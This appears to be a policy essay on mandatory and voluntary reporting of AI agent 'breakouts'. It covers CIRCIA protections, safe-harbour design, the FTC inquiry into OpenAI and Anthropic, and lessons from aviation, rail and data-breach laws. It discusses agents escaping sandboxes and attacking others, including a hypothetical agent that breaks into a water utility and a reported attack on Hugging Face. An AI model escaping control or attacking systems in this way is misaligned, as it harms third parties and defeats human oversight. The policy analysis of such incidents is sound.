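Whistleblowers make fines more effective by raising the chance that violations are discovered. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed protecting employees who report credible AI threats to a federal office. They cited allegations that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from speaking out. They modeled the proposal on California's SB 1047, which would have barred employers from blocking such reports or retaliating against the people who made them. Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill.

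A whistleblower channel would suit breakouts because employees often see what outsiders cannot, such as the agents' message board at OpenAI. But an employee may know only part of the story, so an agency should treat a tip as a reason to ask questions. Anonymity also offers little protection if only five people saw the event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* notes that fear of reprisal persists even in anonymous systems.

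### What CIRCIA protects

CIRCIA protects companies that file reports. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* exempts reports from federal, state and local public-records laws. Filing a report does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection, and nobody can sue a company merely for filing one. When CISA shares a report's contents with infrastructure operators or the public, it must conceal the reporting victim's identity.

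The statute also bars regulators from using information obtained solely through a report to CISA in enforcement against the company. This bar does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its reporting rules by filing with CISA. Regulators can still use reports when they write new cybersecurity rules.

The protection in lawsuits is narrower than it appears. Suppose Larch's agent breaks into a water utility, Larch reports the break-in under a law with the same protections, and the utility sues.

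| Larch's record | Could the utility's lawyers obtain it? |
| --- | --- |
| The report to CISA | No |
| A draft written only for that report | No |
| A memo written for both CISA and Larch's board | Yes, unless it is privileged |
| An engineer's message that the sandbox is online | Yes |
| The agent's transcripts | Yes |

The statute protects the report and any record created for the "sole purpose" of preparing it. The utility can still use the transcripts to prove its case, which is fair, because Larch should not be able to hide ordinary evidence by attaching it to the report. But Larch's lawyers may advise the company to keep the report vague, since a detailed one would show regulators and others what to look for.

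A more serious problem is that Congress wrote the protections for victims. The government may use a report to investigate and prosecute an offence "arising out of" the reported incident. Larch could become the suspect if it reported its own agent's attack, whereas a hacked company would be reporting somebody else's offence. Prosecutors could not present the report at a trial, but they could use it to find the transcripts.

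The word "solely" also limits the protection. A developer should tell the victims of a breakout, and often the public, so a regulator could learn the same facts from those disclosures instead of the report to CISA. The statute would not have stopped Bonta from quoting OpenAI's public statements.

CIRCIA gives a company little reason to report on time. If it misses the deadline and CISA asks about the incident, its answer gets the same protections as a report. The company loses those protections only for information it provides under subpoena. Larch could therefore wait to see whether CISA noticed the incident.

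As worded, the protections also cover voluntary reports of cyber incidents. OpenAI could therefore have reported the Hugging Face attack to CISA in July and claimed the protections, even though CIRCIA did not require it to report. They do not cover a notice sent only to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and they may not cover a harmless escape or a test score, because neither is clearly a cyber incident.

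An older provision protects critical-infrastructure information that companies share voluntarily. Under the U.S. Code (2024), state and local governments that receive this information cannot release it without the submitter's written consent, though they may use it to investigate or prosecute a crime. The provision might help a developer that warns about a flaw in a power company's software, but it is doubtful that it applies to information about a model's exploit capability.

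### Conditions on a safe harbour

A safe harbour for reporting breakouts would need to protect the company an attack came from more than CIRCIA does, without leaving the victim to pay for the damage. If a timely report cancelled all liability, Larch could damage a utility's systems, report it on time and owe the utility nothing. A better version would limit how the government could use the report to punish Larch but still let the utility claim compensation.

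Larch could qualify for the protection by reporting on time, telling the truth, preserving its logs, warning the victims and fixing the fault. It would lose the protection if it concealed the incident or knowingly repeated it. The law should still give some credit for a late report, because otherwise a company that has missed the deadline has no reason to report.

Near misses deserve stronger protection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* finds a consensus in the research that companies and employees should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, because no harm occurred. The government would lose little by waiving the penalty, since it would probably never have learned of the near miss without the report.

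Some evidence suggests that protection encourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report were protected from legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. The survey recorded physicians' expectations rather than their actual reporting. A company's board might also respond differently from a doctor, since it must weigh investors' interests and usually has lawyers who look for gaps in the protection.

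### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can investigate breakouts without a reporting law. It can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and it has used this power against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to secure consumers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

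The FTC made its inquiry public on 30 September. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. Curi (2026) first reported, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October.

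Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public the same day. It warned investors that the inquiry could lead to substantial costs and changes to its models' design, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November, the FTC had not announced any formal action against either company.

The FTC can use its inquiry to obtain records that an incident report would leave out, and can compare, for instance, a company's marketing claims about safety with its internal account of a breakout. But a subpoena is a slow way to learn that an agent has escaped, and the FTC has to know enough to send one. Its power is also poorly suited to breakouts, because a developer that never made promises about its sandboxes has not obviously deceived anybody, and the owner of a hacked website may never have been the developer's customer.

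The FTC's inquiry might make developers less candid. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry includes METR, two of whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. A company that lets in outside investigators now has to consider that a regulator may request the investigators' files as well as its own. The FTC has good reason to want independent evidence, but requesting it could make companies less willing to allow outside investigations.

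FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has added to the problem by suggesting that developers who instruct agents in hacking tests should be liable if those tests lead to real hacks. According to Infobae, he also said that log reviews showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. NIST, NSA and CISA reserve the term "control incident" for uninstructed actions, so a developer that reports one contradicts Ferguson on a point that may decide its liability. Yet the Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson helps lead, wants immediate disclosure.

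### Enforcing the laws that already exist

The White House plans to rely on existing law for now. Scott Kupor, another leader of the Force, said the group would work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. He argues that the country can lead in AI and still be responsible about security, the economy and national sovereignty. Relying on existing law avoids waiting for Congress, and it punishes companies that cause harm without adding paperwork for the rest.

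Legal experts quoted in the same article warn that product-liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. Anti-hacking law usually applies to a person who meant to break in, and after a breakout there may be no such person. Product liability best fits cases where a product on the market injures someone, but Larch's model is unreleased.

Securities law may become more useful. Once Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, the SEC's disclosure rule will apply to the company, but only for incidents that matter to investors. Anthropic's warning about the FTC inquiry shows that a share sale can lead a company to disclose information that no safety law requires.

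Under these laws, the government would not normally learn about an agent that escaped and then stopped. The laws also give a company a reason to avoid creating evidence. Liability works best alongside a duty to report, because a regulator can then punish a company for failing to report an accident, separately from the accident itself.

### Evidence from aviation and rail

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* reviews nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It compares the rules of their reporting systems and draws on earlier research about how well those systems work. The authors chose industries with well-established systems and did not conduct a full cost-benefit analysis. The study is therefore better evidence of why people do or don't report than of whether reporting prevents accidents.

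Its best example of voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports in enforcement. The system began in 1975 and had received more than 2 million reports by 2023, an average of about 42,000 a year. It has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

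Those numbers show that people will report when they trust the recipient, but they do not measure how many crashes the system prevented. A rise in reports of near collisions could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots are willing to report.

The American rail regulator copied the design, again with NASA as the neutral recipient of reports. Confidentiality was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies did, and some later left because they thought the programme was ineffective.

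AI developers may be more like the railroads. They compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Removing names would also protect a developer less than a pilot, since a report about hundreds of agents attacking a popular AI platform would almost certainly be about OpenAI.

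A voluntary AI reporting scheme would need to persuade only a few companies. A scheme that included the five largest developers would cover most of the important tests. But if one of them refused to join, the government would have no view into that company, which might be the one with the weakest safeguards.

### Evidence from medicine, cars and data breaches

Mandatory rules can produce reports. One analysis cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* estimates that manufacturers file 90 per cent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law requires them to. Voluntary reporting in healthcare, by contrast, missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024).

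Companies may not report honestly even when the law requires it. When US rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave regulators confusing replies. One later recalled its vehicles over the same faults the regulator had identified. An AI developer could similarly use a vague term such as "loss of control" to avoid reporting an incident.

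Research on data breaches comes closer to measuring whether reporting reduces harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* summarises a study by Kesari (2023) of US state laws that require companies to report breaches to the state attorney general. Kesari found that these laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average.

Fewer complaints do not necessarily mean fewer breaches. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to report, which would reduce both. Or consumers may have protected their accounts after a warning, which would reduce identity theft even if hackers broke in as often as before. Similarly, a duty to report breakouts might reduce the harm they cause without preventing them, for example by helping a utility change its stolen passwords even if no sandbox became stronger.

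Kesari also found a loophole in some states' laws. They exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the loophole. The exact conditions for reporting apparently affected consumers as well as the number of reports filed.

These results give only moderate support to a mandatory duty, because serious breakouts are rare and so harder to measure than identity theft. A company may also never notice an AI agent, whereas consumers who lose money usually complain. Better evidence from the closest cyber laws will take time, because CIRCIA's duties are not yet in force and the Cyber Resilience Act's began only in September 2026.

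In 2026, OpenAI alone reported far more incidents to California than the roughly 30 that TechRadar found in four companies' public disclosures. The two counts may use different definitions and cover different periods, so the gap doesn't measure how much companies concealed. But voluntary disclosures have probably left out many incidents that at least one developer knew about.

If a duty to report breakouts took effect, the number of reports would almost certainly rise at first, even if agents had not become more dangerous. A later fall could mean that companies had stopped looking, rather than that agents had become safer. A better measure would be how often random checks of transcripts found unreported breakouts.

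### Companies that want rules, and a voluntary alternative

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September. On 30 November, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic separately renewed their calls for tighter limits on advanced AI. Both cited their own decisions to pause the testing or release of models that fell short of safety standards, according to Grande (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

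A careful company has a commercial reason to want such rules. Competitors can go ahead while it pauses voluntarily, and if it chooses to disclose an incident, it may be the only one in the headlines. OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out is a good argument for making every frontier developer report, though OpenAI may not have meant it as one. A national law could also replace several state laws with one set of rules. But a company can support regulation in general without accepting a 24-hour deadline or a large fine.

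The Frontier Model Forum runs a voluntary information exchange. According to its workshop slides for NIST, members share information about flaws in models, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Engineers can share this continually, without first deciding whether an event meets a legal definition. But these categories don't obviously cover a breakout in which a model attacks somebody else, and the Forum is not involved in mandatory reporting.

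The Forum warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. If describing a weakness to another company started a 72-hour reporting deadline, engineers might stop sharing what they find. Lawmakers can avoid this by starting the deadline when the developer learns of an incident and stating that the exchange itself does not start it. They could also clarify how antitrust law applies to sharing safety information, a question Anthropic raised in 2023.

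Croxton and colleagues proposed a voluntary reporting system run by government, with NIST as the likely recipient. Companies could keep their reports private, but those that shared them with other contributors would get earlier or fuller access to the data. The group expected this, along with confidentiality and public trust, to encourage participation. These incentives might work well for near misses and unusual test results, but they are less convincing for a break-in that could cost a company millions, because access to a database is a small reward.

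### Cost, leaks, overload and large firms

The cost to government would probably be modest. Croxton and colleagues estimated that their voluntary hub would cost $10–25 million a year, compared with the $73.9 million that CIRCIA received in the 2024 financial year. A mandatory system would need more staff than the hub to check reports and enforce deadlines, but it would deal with far fewer companies than CIRCIA. Developers would bear the larger expense because they would have to store and search transcripts, though a company running tests this dangerous should probably be searching its transcripts anyway.

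Critics also worry, with good reason, that reports could leak. CIRCIA requires CISA to protect reports at least to the government's "moderate" security standard, the middle of three levels. That may be adequate for a timeline of a past break-in, but it is too low for working exploits or details of how to steal a model. The agency can inspect such material at the developer's office if it needs to.

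Overload is a harder problem. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from news stories, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents in September 2023, or about five reports per incident. Grouping reports by incident would help, but somebody would still have to read the new cases. The Frontier Model Forum is right that a reporting mandate cannot substitute for the capacity to respond. This is a reason to fund the agency and start with serious breakouts, but the mandate is still needed because a larger staff would have little to respond to without reports.

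A reporting duty could also favour large companies, which have lawyers to handle the forms and lobbyists to influence the rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* warns that an AI regulator as close to industry as the FAA might begin to serve the companies it oversees. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would spare most start-ups, because few can afford a training run of that size. It would also miss a small company that turned a downloaded model into a capable hacking agent. A narrow duty requiring businesses that use agents to report only break-ins could cover that company too.
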